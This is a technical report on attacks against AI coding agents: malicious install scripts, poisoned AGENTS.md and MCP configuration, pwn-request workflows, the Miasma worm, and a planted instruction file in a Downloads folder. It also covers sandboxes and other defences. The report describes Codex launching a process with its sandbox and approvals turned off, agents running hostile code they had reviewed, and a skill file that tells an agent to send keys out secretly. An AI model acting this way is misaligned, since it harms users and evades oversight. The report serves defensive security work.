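GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm now skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project allows them. The same rule covers the compilation step that npm used to start automatically for some packages with no install script. Attackers had begun to exploit that step by June. By default, npm also does not fetch dependencies directly from Git or other web addresses. Previously, a dependency from Git could make npm run a different program in place of Git, even when the user had turned install scripts off.

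Some packages don't work without their scripts, so npm lets users approve scripts package by package. npm's documentation says an approval normally covers only the installed version, so an update needs a new approval. Users can instead approve a package by name, which also covers future versions. Cursor's old approval of MCP servers had the same weakness.

npm stores these approvals in the project's package.json, and GitHub advises teams to commit them. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* sees an advantage in this, because a team can review each approval in a pull request and share the result. But a stranger's repository can arrive with its author's approvals already in place. The developer who clones it may think that npm 12 blocks all its dependencies' scripts, when it blocks only those the author left out. This resembles the Claude Code flaw in which a project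 could approve its own MCP servers.

An agent may also undo the protection while fixing an error. Deno's *Run npm lifecycle scripts* gives an example in which Deno, another tool that runs JavaScript, installs a database package but skips the build script the package needs to work. Deno then prints a warning with the command for approving scripts. An agent trying to get the project running would have good reason to run that command, much as Claude Code followed the error message in 0DIN's test. npm and pnpm can each approve all waiting packages at once, which would be the quickest but least careful fix. An agent should name the package that needs its script and ask the user to approve only that one.

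Blocking install scripts doesn't stop code that runs later. As NodeSource explains, installing an npm package doesn't load its main code, but running a program or test that uses the package does. An attacker can therefore put hostile code there instead of in an install script. NVIDIA's library worked this way, in a language whose package manager has no install scripts to block.

### What an agent can check before a build

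An agent can read scripts and dependency lists without running them, and in a small project this takes little time. Each check leaves gaps.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the install, build or test command and the scripts it calls | A script that downloads something and runs it | What the download will contain |
| List dependencies with install scripts, including those the project already allows | Packages that run code on installation | Code that runs when a program or test loads the package |
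| Look for network use | Connections the task doesn't need | Hostile content from an address that seems routine |
| Compare dependencies with the last version the user accepted | Packages new to the project | Hostile code in a familiar package at a version the user already accepted |
| Check when each version came out | Releases too recent for others to have examined | An older malicious release that nobody has noticed |

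Comparing with an earlier version works well for a project the user already knows. After a colleague's update, the agent might find two new packages and one new script, which a person can review in a few minutes. A first clone has no earlier version to compare with. A familiar name doesn't make a package safe either, since the worms that spread through npm in 2025 published malicious versions of existing packages.

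pnpm has automated the check on age. Since version 11, released in April 2026, it won't install any version published less than 24 hours earlier unless the user changes the setting. This gives other people a day to discover a malicious release, at the cost of delaying urgent fixes by the same day.

The agent also has to avoid running code during the check. Gradle executes a project's build files when it reads them, so even using it to list the available tasks can run a stranger's code. The agent can avoid this by opening the build files as plain text.

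An agent can misjudge a script even after reading it. In AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its similar auto-review mode both inspected a hostile program in a repository they were reviewing for security, then ran it. A check is therefore most useful when, before the first build, it gives the user a short list of the scripts that will run, the packages that supply them and the addresses they contact.

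## Agents that run on pull requests with nobody to ask

Many projects run coding agents on a build server, a machine that compiles and tests code automatically, for instance whenever someone opens a pull request. Nobody is present during these runs to answer a trust prompt or read a list of scripts, so such a list doesn't help.

GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, runs the jobs defined in a workflow file in the repository, each on a machine called a runner. Jobs that publish packages or deploy a website need credentials, which GitHub stores as secrets and supplies to the job. These secrets can include cloud passwords, signing certificates and the agent's API key. GitHub also issues each job a token for the repository. Anyone who can run code in the job may be able to steal these credentials, and could use a stolen publishing key to send altered software to the project's users.

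Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer an action, a ready-made workflow step that runs the company's agent. According to Anthropic, a maintainer can mention @claude in a comment on a pull request to ask for a review or a fix. A workflow can also start the agent automatically on every pull request.

The agent needs the contributor's files to review a contribution. If the job puts them in the folder where the agent starts, that folder will contain the contributor's copies of AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the project settings and the MCP definitions. The agent may then follow instructions and start programs chosen by the person whose work it is reviewing.

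### Which runs receive secrets

Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the project on GitHub. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the ordinary `pull_request` event runs the workflow file from the pull request itself, which a stranger may have edited. GitHub therefore gives runs from forks a read-only token and withholds the other secrets.

The `pull_request_target` event supplies secrets, and by default it uses only files from the project's default branch. It becomes dangerous when a workflow fetches the contributor's version of the code and runs any of it, even through an ordinary test command. GitHub calls this pattern a "pwn request" and blames it for multiple supply-chain compromises. Jobs that start when someone comments on a pull request can have the same problem.

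A workflow that runs an agent may contain no build or test command that would alert a reviewer, but starting the agent in the contributor's folder can be enough to run code.

### The flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action

When Claude Code runs unattended, it treats the working folder as trusted. According to a comment in a March 2026 code change by Anthropic, it acts on the project's settings before any check on tool permissions. This can include running hooks, changing environment variables and starting MCP servers. Anthropic's GitHub Action made this worse by enabling all the project's MCP servers, so a contributor could start one by supplying only a `.mcp.json` file.

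In the TrustFall report, published on 7 May 2026, Utevsky demonstrated the attack on an unattended run. The action starts Claude Code without a terminal, so the trust prompt never appears. In a test repository, a server from the project sent the runner's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an address the researchers controlled. The data arrived seconds after the workflow started.

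Anthropic's argument that accepting the trust prompt counts as consent doesn't work on a build server, where nobody has accepted anything. Anthropic had already treated a similar flaw in its Claude Code action as a vulnerability. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026), the security company reported the flaw on 12 February, and an automated triage system classed it as a configuration issue the next day. After Tenable objected, Anthropic reopened the report and eventually rated the flaw medium severity. It confirmed a fix on 24 March.

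That was six weeks before TrustFall appeared. Utevsky doesn't say which version of the action the test used, but the attack as described should not have worked on pull requests if the action was up to date. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, published only in July, lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version, whereas Tenable lists 1.0.78. Administrators who install 1.0.78 or later will have the fix according to both sources.

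The warning still applies to people who run Claude Code on a build server without this action. Anthropic also publishes a simpler base action, which does not check who started the run or replace the contributor's configuration, according to its *Security* page.

### The Gemini CLI flaw rated 10.0

Google made a similar mistake in Gemini CLI. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0 in Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). In unattended runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the working folder and loaded the folder's settings and environment variables, so a pull request could run code on the build server. Novee Security, one of the two companies whose researchers found the flaw, wrote in a report quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that the code ran before the agent's sandbox started.

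The advisory also covers a flaw that depended on the model's behavior. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool call, and operators could combine it with a list of permitted commands. The mode ignored the details of that list, so permitting one harmless command permitted every command. Text planted in a GitHub issue could then lead the model to run a command the operator had not listed.

Both flaws affected Gemini CLI before 0.39.1, the preview version 0.40.0-preview.2 and Google's GitHub action before 0.1.22. The action installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, but workflows that specify an older version need a manual update. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* also lists the advisory as CVE-2026-12537.

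The Gemini CLI flaw scored 10.0 and the flaw in Claude Code's action scored 5.3, although both let a pull request run code near a project's secrets. The scores come from different versions of the rating system. The Claude Code flaw was also rated as requiring the attacker to have some privileges and other conditions to hold, while the Gemini CLI flaw was rated as requiring neither.

Google's fix requires the operator to declare a folder trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's configuration. Existing workflows lose their project settings until someone adds that declaration. Operators who handle strangers' pull requests are supposed to restrict the workflow before adding it.

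In Google's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*, every example workflow declares the folder trusted. The examples also replace many shell commands with tools that only read and search files. This limits what the model can do, but it doesn't stop the program from loading a trusted folder's settings. An operator who copies the declaration also has to keep the contributor's settings out of the folder.

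Gemini CLI's page on trusted folders says an unattended run in an untrusted folder stops with an error if the folder trust feature is on, but the feature is off by default. The advisory instead describes explicit trust as a requirement for all unattended runs. Operators can avoid depending on either description by turning the feature on.

### Loading configuration from the main branch

Anthropic changed its action so that, before Claude Code starts, it deletes the pull request's `.claude` folder, `.mcp.json` and a few other configuration files, then restores the base branch's copies. The base branch is the one the pull request asks to change, usually the main branch, and a maintainer has already accepted its contents. If the base branch has no copy of a file, or the restoration fails, the file stays deleted.

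Replacing the whole folder means Anthropic doesn't have to identify every dangerous setting. But the action can't test a contributor's improvements to a hook before the merge. Anthropic also acknowledges that if Claude later commits every changed file, the commit can undo the contributor's legitimate edits to `.claude`.

The list of files that the action restores still has to be complete. The March version left out CLAUDE.md. By late April the list included the CLAUDE.md in the root folder but not those in subfolders, according to *fix*, a proposed change to the action (mahangu, 2026). It also left out AGENTS.md, which Claude Code began to read only in September. Teams that rely on AGENTS.md should check whether their version of the action restores it.

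For workflows that run with secrets, Anthropic recommends checking out only the base branch. If the agent needs the contributor's files, the workflow can put them in a subfolder and leave the reviewed version in the root. Claude Code then starts with the reviewed settings, but it may load a CLAUDE.md from the subfolder when it opens files there. The proposal by mahangu avoids a similar problem by renaming the instruction files it saves for the reviewer.

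Neither arrangement makes the contributor's build scripts safe, because an agent that runs the pull request's tests is running the contributor's code, no matter which CLAUDE.md it has read.

### Other remedies and their costs

A workflow can remove instruction files that come from a pull request. OpenAI's *Security* tells users of its Codex action to treat AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md and similar files from a pull request as untrusted input. Deleting them keeps their text out of the agent's standing instructions, but the agent loses the project's conventions and may give a less useful review. The agent should still be able to read the deleted text as part of the change under review.

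Running the agent without secrets limits what an attacker can steal, but the agent needs an API key to contact its model. Anthropic notes that on public repositories, its sample review workflow therefore runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository. Contributions from strangers, which may need review most, get no automatic review.

A project can split the work so that the agent's job has few privileges and a separate job posts the review. OpenAI's sample workflow posts the review from a separate job, though it still gives the agent's job an API key. The posting job should treat the agent's output only as text, since the pull request may have influenced that output.

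Utevsky recommends running the agent only after a merge, when a person has already reviewed the files. This suits tasks such as updating documentation or preparing a release. An agent that runs after the merge can't help a maintainer decide whether to merge, which is the purpose of most review agents.

Vendors also restrict who can start a run. This keeps strangers from using up the project's API budget, but it doesn't check who wrote the files. In Tenable's example, an authorized maintainer started the action on a hostile pull request.

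In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout step to refuse a fork's code in `pull_request_target` runs and some related ones, unless the workflow opts out. The change doesn't cover runs started by comments, which is how Tenable's maintainer started the action, or workflows that fetch the code with other commands. Workflows pinned to an exact older version of the step don't get the protection until someone updates them. GitHub also planned to start blocking `pull_request_target` by default in affected public repositories on 2 December 2026, though owners can still allow it.

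### What the vendors' actions do by default

The table summarizes what the companies documented between April and November 2026. The Codex row draws on OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, and the Gemini row draws on Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* and the example workflows.

| Action | Who can start it | Which project files the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action | People with write access; no bots unless listed | Listed configuration and instruction files from the base branch, the rest from the pull request |
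| Claude Code base action | No check | Whatever the workflow puts in the folder |
| Codex action | People with write access | Whatever the workflow puts in the folder; the sample uses the pull request merged with the main branch |
| Gemini CLI action | Depends on the workflow; Google prefers a maintainer to start reviews | Project settings load once the operator declares trust, as all the examples do |

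Of these, only the main Claude Code action automatically replaces a contributor's configuration. Codex's default instead helps protect the API key from theft by removing the agent's ability to run commands as an administrator. However, OpenAI's sample workflow still leaves the contributor's AGENTS.md in the folder where Codex starts.

### A pull request that edits AGENTS.md

Suppose a project's AGENTS.md requires single quotes in JavaScript. A contributor who prefers double quotes changes the rule to match and adds a page that uses them. The contributor means no harm and explains the change in the pull request. A maintainer then asks an agent to review the pull request.

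| Remedy | Which AGENTS.md the agent follows | Likely comment on the quotes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The contributor's | The new page follows the rules |
| Restore AGENTS.md from the main branch | The main branch's | The new page breaks the rules |
| Main branch in the root, pull request in a subfolder | The main branch's in Codex; Claude Code may also load the contributor's | The new page breaks the rules, or the rules conflict |
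| Remove the pull request's instruction files | Neither | Perhaps none |
| Run without secrets | The contributor's, if the agent can run at all | The new page follows the rules |
| Run only after merge | The contributor's, which a maintainer has now accepted | The new page follows the rules, but the review comes too late to affect the merge |

Withholding secrets reduces the damage an attacker could do, but the agent still applies the pull request's rule. Restoring the main branch's file makes the agent apply the main branch's rule instead, which produces a more useful review here because it draws attention to the disagreement. The agent still shouldn't decide which quotes the project uses.

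The maintainer should read the change to AGENTS.md personally, since merging it will affect every later review. Utevsky suggests an automatic check that fails when a pull request adds or changes `.mcp.json`, so that a person has to approve the file before the agent runs. A project could apply the same check to AGENTS.md.

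## Attacks found outside the laboratory

Researchers found nearly all the flaws described so far and tested them on their own machines, using harmless stand-ins for malicious code. There is less evidence that attackers use the same routes, and its quality varies. In some cases, an outsider planted hostile files in projects that other people use. In others, somebody uploaded a suspicious file to a scanning service, which proves that the file exists but not that it harmed anyone.

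### Fake job interviews

Microsoft has described fake job interviews in which attackers asked developers to open and trust a project. Candidates expect to work on unfamiliar code in a programming interview, and they may feel that refusing to trust the project means refusing the exercise. A clearer trust prompt gives little protection if the interviewer has already told the candidate to accept it.

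Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra examined one such sample, the editor task in a coding-challenge folder mentioned earlier. It reached VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service, on 19 March 2026, and security engines missed it for several days. Once a developer opened the folder, the task led to code being downloaded from GitHub and run in memory. An analyst at Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it tracks.

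The downloaded code closely resembled campaigns against IT professionals that are often attributed to North Korea. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't name the attacker or estimate how many people opened the project. The resemblance also doesn't show that this sample was used in the interviews Microsoft described.

### Start hooks that remain after a package is gone

A hostile hook can come from a third-party package as well as from the project's authors. The malicious-package record MAL-2026-3648 covers npm packages that installed start hooks for Claude Code.

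A post on the developer blogging site CoderLegion describes a worm, or self-spreading program, that left hooks of this kind. When a developer opened the repository in an editor or started an agent session, the hooks downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run a credential stealer. The hooks stayed on disk even after the package was removed and npm's cache was cleared. Several security companies independently traced the same two files.

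The number of affected machines is hard to establish because outsiders can't search developers' disks for leftover hooks. In July, npm decided to block install scripts by default, which makes it harder for new packages to plant hooks during installation but doesn't remove existing ones.

### The Miasma worm

Miasma is the best-documented case of attackers using agent configuration on a large scale. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), it spread in two ways on 3 June 2026. Attackers published 57 malicious packages on npm, in more than 286 versions, and triggered the code through the compilation step that npm started automatically at the time. Simultaneously, they pushed commits directly to source repositories on GitHub.

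SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one of these commits, to a project called mantine-datatable. The commit was presented as a dependency update from GitHub's automation, and its title included an instruction for the build server to skip the usual checks. It was unsigned, so the author's name didn't prove who had made it. It added six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth, a 4.3 MB program.

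Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of configuration that started this program:

- settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Visual Studio Code
- files for the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler

All seven contained the same short command. Some ran it when a developer opened the folder or started an agent, in most cases after a trust prompt. Others ran it when a developer installed dependencies or ran tests. A developer could therefore run the worm without ever using a coding agent, and using several of these tools gave it more ways to run.

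The program searched for credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, then copied them to public GitHub repositories that the attackers had created. The program was too large for GitHub's code search to index, but infected projects could still be found by searching for the small configuration files.

SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories, but the count doesn't measure how many developers opened them, how many accepted a trust prompt or how many lost credentials. It also doesn't show how many infections came through an agent's settings rather than a package manager's, since the same program ran either way.

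### An attack on build servers

In February 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw attacked the build systems of well-known open-source projects. Cohen (2026) reports in *Hackerbot-Claw* that the account was at least partly autonomous and used seven techniques against six projects, opening 14 pull requests in about 37 hours of activity. Cohen confirmed that the account's code ran in three repositories. In contrast, daily.dev counts five techniques and seven targets, and reports that code ran in at least five of those targets.

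Trivy, a security scanner, suffered the worst damage. The attacker stole an access token, took over the repository and deleted years of releases. Most of the techniques daily.dev lists exploited unsafe workflows, including the "pwn request" pattern that GitHub warns about, and only one was prompt injection. daily.dev credits Claude with the only fully successful defense, presumably against the prompt injection.

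### Hostile text for the model

Attackers also write instructions for models. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill file that told an agent to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address. It described the transfer as maintenance and advised the agent not to tell the user. The file had been active for nearly two months without a single detection. They also report that VirusTotal submissions of skill files containing risky or malicious instructions have risen steadily since the start of 2026. Some of these files were probably harmless, and submissions would rise as skills became more popular even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

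The largest reported case of this kind is unconfirmed. In *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files*, Alfred and Bob (2026) wrote that the security company JFrog had reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files in the week of 27 October. Their post describes a scanner they built in response, but it doesn't link to JFrog's report, name any of the repositories or say whether an agent read the files and followed the instructions in them.

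The post is a weak basis for the figure. Bob is itself a coding agent, and the post counts an academic paper among three "campaigns" that week. The 42 repositories may well exist, but without JFrog's own evidence nobody can tell whether attackers broke into established projects or created empty ones. Empty repositories would be a much smaller threat, because attackers would still have to persuade people to clone them.

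### The planted file in a Downloads folder

The most fully described case of a hostile instruction file involves one computer. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious npm package. Company researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the attempted installation to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running.

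The AGENTS.md file described in *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. A passage near the end presented installing an npm package as preparing tools for the user's task. The file also contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings and register an MCP server chosen by the attacker. Forever Security blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, and npm has since removed the package.

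In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) adds that the package belonged to MALFEX, a campaign that delivered malware to Windows computers. But the planted file started the installation through a tool found on macOS. If both details are right, a completed installation might not have delivered the campaign's usual malware to that customer's machine.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security's researchers showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, under a name the page chooses, but they have no evidence that this happened to the customer. Such a download is less hidden than their report suggests. David cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, and Brave asked for approval.

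The attack also requires someone to start an agent in that folder. Forever Security says this happens at about half of its customer companies, though that could mean as few as one employee at each. It recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions in the folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents there to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded.

### Forever Security's own tests

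The company then ran the attack itself, so the success rates come from a demonstration, not from the customer's computer. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts when the researchers opened Codex in Downloads and gave it a task. Most attempts used a stand-in that only opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

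Markovic reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but that the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The user's earlier decision to trust the folder then applies to files added later. The attack changes machine-wide settings, so every later Codex session, in any project, also runs the attacker's command.

Accounts differ on how Codex got past its sandbox, which had blocked the download. Cornelißen writes that Codex started a second process with the sandbox and approvals turned off, and quotes the company as saying that the model itself wrote the option that disabled them. David says the file told Codex to use that option. It matters whether the model removed a safeguard on its own initiative to finish the job or followed a malicious instruction.

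For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, modeled on the attacker's. In it, they asked the agent to save a setting that redirected its requests to their server, which they described as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code did so in about half the tests, exposing the user's login token. Cornelißen adds that the researchers used a captured token to access Anthropic's real service as that user. They got code to run during the same session in about a fifth of cases.

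Anthropic had already stopped Claude Code from applying this setting before the user accepts the trust prompt. That fix doesn't help here, because the agent writes the setting itself during a session the user has started.

The researchers tested Codex with an attacker's file and Claude Code with one they had written, and they counted different outcomes as success, so the two rates can't be used to compare the products' safety. They did find Claude much harder to fool, which is informative because they were trying to make the attack work.

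### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Neither company had responded publicly by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Forever Security argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed.

That argument suits a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. Cornelißen points out that the company's report is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The Claude Code tests also weaken the argument. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve the change of address and often refuses changes that look wrong. Cornelißen credits the approval request with stopping the attack about half the time. A developer can therefore reduce the danger without making the agent ignore instruction files, for example by requiring approval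 whenever the agent tries to change its own settings.

### Whether attackers prefer text or configuration

| Case | What carried the attack | Did it depend on the model? | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding-challenge project | Editor task | No | One sample, victims unknown |
| npm packages (MAL-2026-3648) | Claude Code start hooks | No | Number of machines unknown |
| Miasma | Configuration for seven tools | No | 121 repositories and 57 npm packages |
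| hackerbot-claw | Mostly unsafe build workflows | For one technique | Code ran in three projects, or at least five |
| Credential-stealing skill | Text | Yes | One sample, victims unknown |
| JFrog's 42 repositories | AGENTS.md text | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Downloads folder | AGENTS.md text | Yes | One machine, installation blocked |

In these cases, the attacks with the most confirmed damage didn't depend on a model following malicious instructions. Attackers have good reasons to prefer configuration, because it takes effect whatever the model does and it let the attackers behind Miasma reuse one command across seven tools, including package managers that have no model.

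An attacker who can tamper with the agent's own software needs neither method. On 29 October 2026, somebody published an altered version of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Its malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. Cursor estimated that the altered version affected at most 5,000 users, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*. By 2 November, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how the attacker published it under Anthropic's verified account.

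The published cases are not a representative sample, and the true share of attacks that use text may be larger than the table suggests. Configuration attacks are easier to count because one search for a known command can find every project that contains it, whereas hostile text can take any wording. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra say that malicious instruction and settings files often go undetected by scanners that look for known patterns, and Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their scanner could miss an attack written in plain language. Forever Security noticed the planted AGENTS.md only because it named a package already known to be malicious.

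Publicity biases the reported cases in the other direction. A text file that takes control of an AI agent is new, so it attracts more interest than another malicious editor task. Several security news sites covered a single blocked installation within days. Most of the companies reporting these attacks also sell ways to detect them, so they have a reason to publish cases that their products caught. No one has published how many attacks of each kind were attempted, so counting reported cases can't show which kind attackers use more often.

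Some attacks combine the two methods. The file in the Downloads folder instructed the model to register an MCP server in Codex's machine-wide settings. If the model complied once, Codex would start the server in every later session without the attacker having to persuade the model again.

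## Limiting what a repository can do after it is trusted

A hostile file can get past trust prompts, saved approvals and the model's own judgement. Other defenses limit the damage by restricting which settings a project can change, which files the agent can write and what a running command can access. Each also interferes with ordinary work, and developers may turn off a defense that annoys them too much.

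### Project settings that can only tighten permissions

One limit is to let project settings tighten permissions but not loosen them. The agent can then do only what both the user and the project allow, so a hostile author could use these settings only to make the agent less useful. Suppose a user lets the agent run tests and push commits without asking. If the project forbids pushing, the agent can still run tests but can't push. If the project allows deployments, that setting has no effect, because the user never allowed them.

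Honest teams lose some convenience, though. The web application described earlier lets Claude Code run the test command without asking, but under a strict rule, every colleague would have to allow that command separately. Claude Code and Codex both apply the rule only to some settings.

Claude Code applies a repository's allow rules only after the repository is trusted, and it always ignores some settings from a repository. In May, a project could still request the setting that bypasses permission prompts, and Claude Code displayed the red warning that Utevsky described. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored that request. A project also can't turn off the sandbox's file restrictions.

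For most other settings, the project's value overrides the user's. Anthropic lets a project list commands that should run outside the sandbox, though these still go through the usual permission checks. Before version 2.1.285, a project could also allow retries outside the sandbox even if the user had forbidden them.

OpenAI's *Config basics* ranks a trusted project's configuration above the user's, and the list of project settings that Codex ignores, described earlier, doesn't include the sandbox mode or the approval policy. A trusted project therefore seems able to override the user's choices for both. Users who only want an explanation of some code can avoid this by marking the project as untrusted.

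Cursor's editor has a workspace trust feature, but it is off by default, according to a copy of Cursor's security page on Tech Dev Notes (2026). Users who turn it on can open a new project in a restricted mode, which breaks the AI features. For untrusted repositories, Cursor recommends a basic text editor instead.

### Limits that an employer enforces

Companies can apply the rule more strictly. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes settings that an administrator installs on every developer's machine and that outrank all others. For a few security settings, a lower level can still override the administrator's value, but only with a stricter one. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* lists options that make Claude Code accept permission rules, hooks or the list of allowed MCP servers only from managed settings. With the option for hooks turned on,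 a team's formatter hook would stop working until the administrator added it.

Codex has a similar requirements file. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, if a setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. Administrators can add rules that forbid a command or make Codex ask before running it, but not rules that allow one. When rules conflict, the strictest applies.

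Some companies have Codex download its requirements from OpenAI when the user signs in. If the download fails and Codex has no valid saved copy, it continues without the requirements. A company that can't accept this could install the requirements file on each machine instead.

The list of approved MCP servers also leaves a gap, because Codex checks a server's name and its command or address but not the program's contents. In a commit note copied on git.halfakop.ru, an OpenAI developer acknowledges that somebody could replace the program at an approved path, and explains that checking a hash would break updates.

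A developer without an administrator can get some of this protection in Claude Code by passing settings on the command line. These settings override the project's files for that session. If they disable retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox in other ways.

### Agents that change their own configuration

Limits on project settings are less useful if the agent can write settings itself. In 2025, some editors asked before running a command but let the agent create files in the project without asking, including configuration files. Text planted in the repository, a web page or a chat message could therefore lead the model to write a setting that started a command or turned off approval prompts, and the editor would apply it.

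NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* describes a gap in Cursor's approval rules. The agent needed approval to edit an existing MCP configuration file but not to create a new one. If a project had no such file, planted text could lead the agent to create one containing a command, which Cursor would then run.

In an example from Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, the planted text arrived in a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. Cursor applied the suggested edit and ran the command before the user could reject the edit. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9.

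Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by one of the people who found the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773, explains that the agent could change the project's editor settings without approval. One of those settings turned off all later requests for confirmation and took effect immediately. The agent could then run any command specified in the planted text.

Microsoft received that report on 29 June 2025 and fixed the flaw in August. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, the fix requires the user's approval for configuration changes that affect security. But Ari Marzouk, a security researcher who had independently found the same flaw, later bypassed the fix. In a November post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzouk announced that Microsoft had fixed the bypass under a new identifier, CVE-2025-64660.

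Marzouk's wider survey, IDEsaster, followed in December 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that over six months it found more than 30 flaws in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot, Zed and Cline, and that 24 had received CVEs. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code. For example, reloading a settings file as soon as it changes is harmless while only the user can edit it. Several attacks worked against every AI editor Marzouk tested. The survey doesn't measure how often attackers used these flaws.

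### Making configuration read-only

Asking for approval before each configuration change relies on the user to notice a bad one. A stronger fix is to prevent the agent's commands from writing to configuration files. NVIDIA advises companies to block all writes to agent configuration and to block writes to known sensitive paths even if the user approves them.

Claude Code's sandbox makes the project's settings, hooks, skills and MCP definitions read-only, along with Git's hooks and configuration and the settings of two families of code editor. The operating system enforces this on every process that a sandboxed command starts, so a build script can't change the files. The sandbox also blocks the creation of any of these files that don't exist yet, which Cursor failed to do. On Linux, it puts an empty read-only placeholder where the file would go.

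OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection for the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders in Codex's default sandbox.

This protection can interfere with Git. Switching branches can fail in Claude Code if Git needs to replace a protected file, and a commit in Codex may need approval to run outside the sandbox. If a session ends abruptly, leftover placeholders can also prevent Claude Code from saving the user's permission choices.

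Neither company's list of protected files includes the project's own CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which agents often help to write. Users should still check for new or changed instruction files after a build, because in NVIDIA's test a library created an AGENTS.md file during one.

### What the sandboxes cover

A sandbox still helps if the user approved the wrong command or a familiar script has changed. The table compares the sandboxes that Claude Code and Codex provide on the user's own machine.

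| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, including temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Most of the computer, including credential files unless the user blocks them | Almost anything, as of April 2026 |
| Network access | Only sites that the user or the auto mode classifier allows | Off unless the user turns it on or approves a command |
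| What runs outside | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers and helper commands | MCP tools; in the GitSpawn flaws, Git commands started by Codex itself |
| Works directly on Windows? | No | Yes |

Hooks and local MCP servers run outside Claude Code's sandbox, so turning the sandbox on would not have contained the start hooks that Miasma added to projects. Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime that wraps the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and servers. Anthropic rates the runtime's setup effort as low, and the runtime doesn't require Docker, a program for running software in containers.

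A sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Attackers can also send data through a site the user has allowed. Anthropic warns about allowing broad domains such as github.com, and Miasma copied stolen credentials to public repositories on GitHub. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

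Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without approval, which can reduce the number of prompts. But some things don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker and most database connections. When a command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry, and in auto mode the classifier reviews the command.

In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry runs without a prompt, and sandboxed commands can contact sites outside the allowed list. Someone who turns off prompts because they trust the sandbox therefore loses much of its protection, unless they also forbid retries and lock the list. By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, but users can make it exit instead.

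### Disposable machines and short-lived credentials

Datadog's *Before the First Prompt* recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. If the whole agent runs inside a virtual machine or container, its hooks, servers and Git commands run there too. Deleting the environment removes any hooks left inside it. But the developer has to set up the project's tools there first, and copying the project folder back to a normal machine can bring the hostile files with it.

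An isolated environment doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

Keeping credentials away from the agent reduces what an attacker can steal. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex supplies secrets while it sets up the project, then removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a misled agent, but not from a malicious package that runs during setup.

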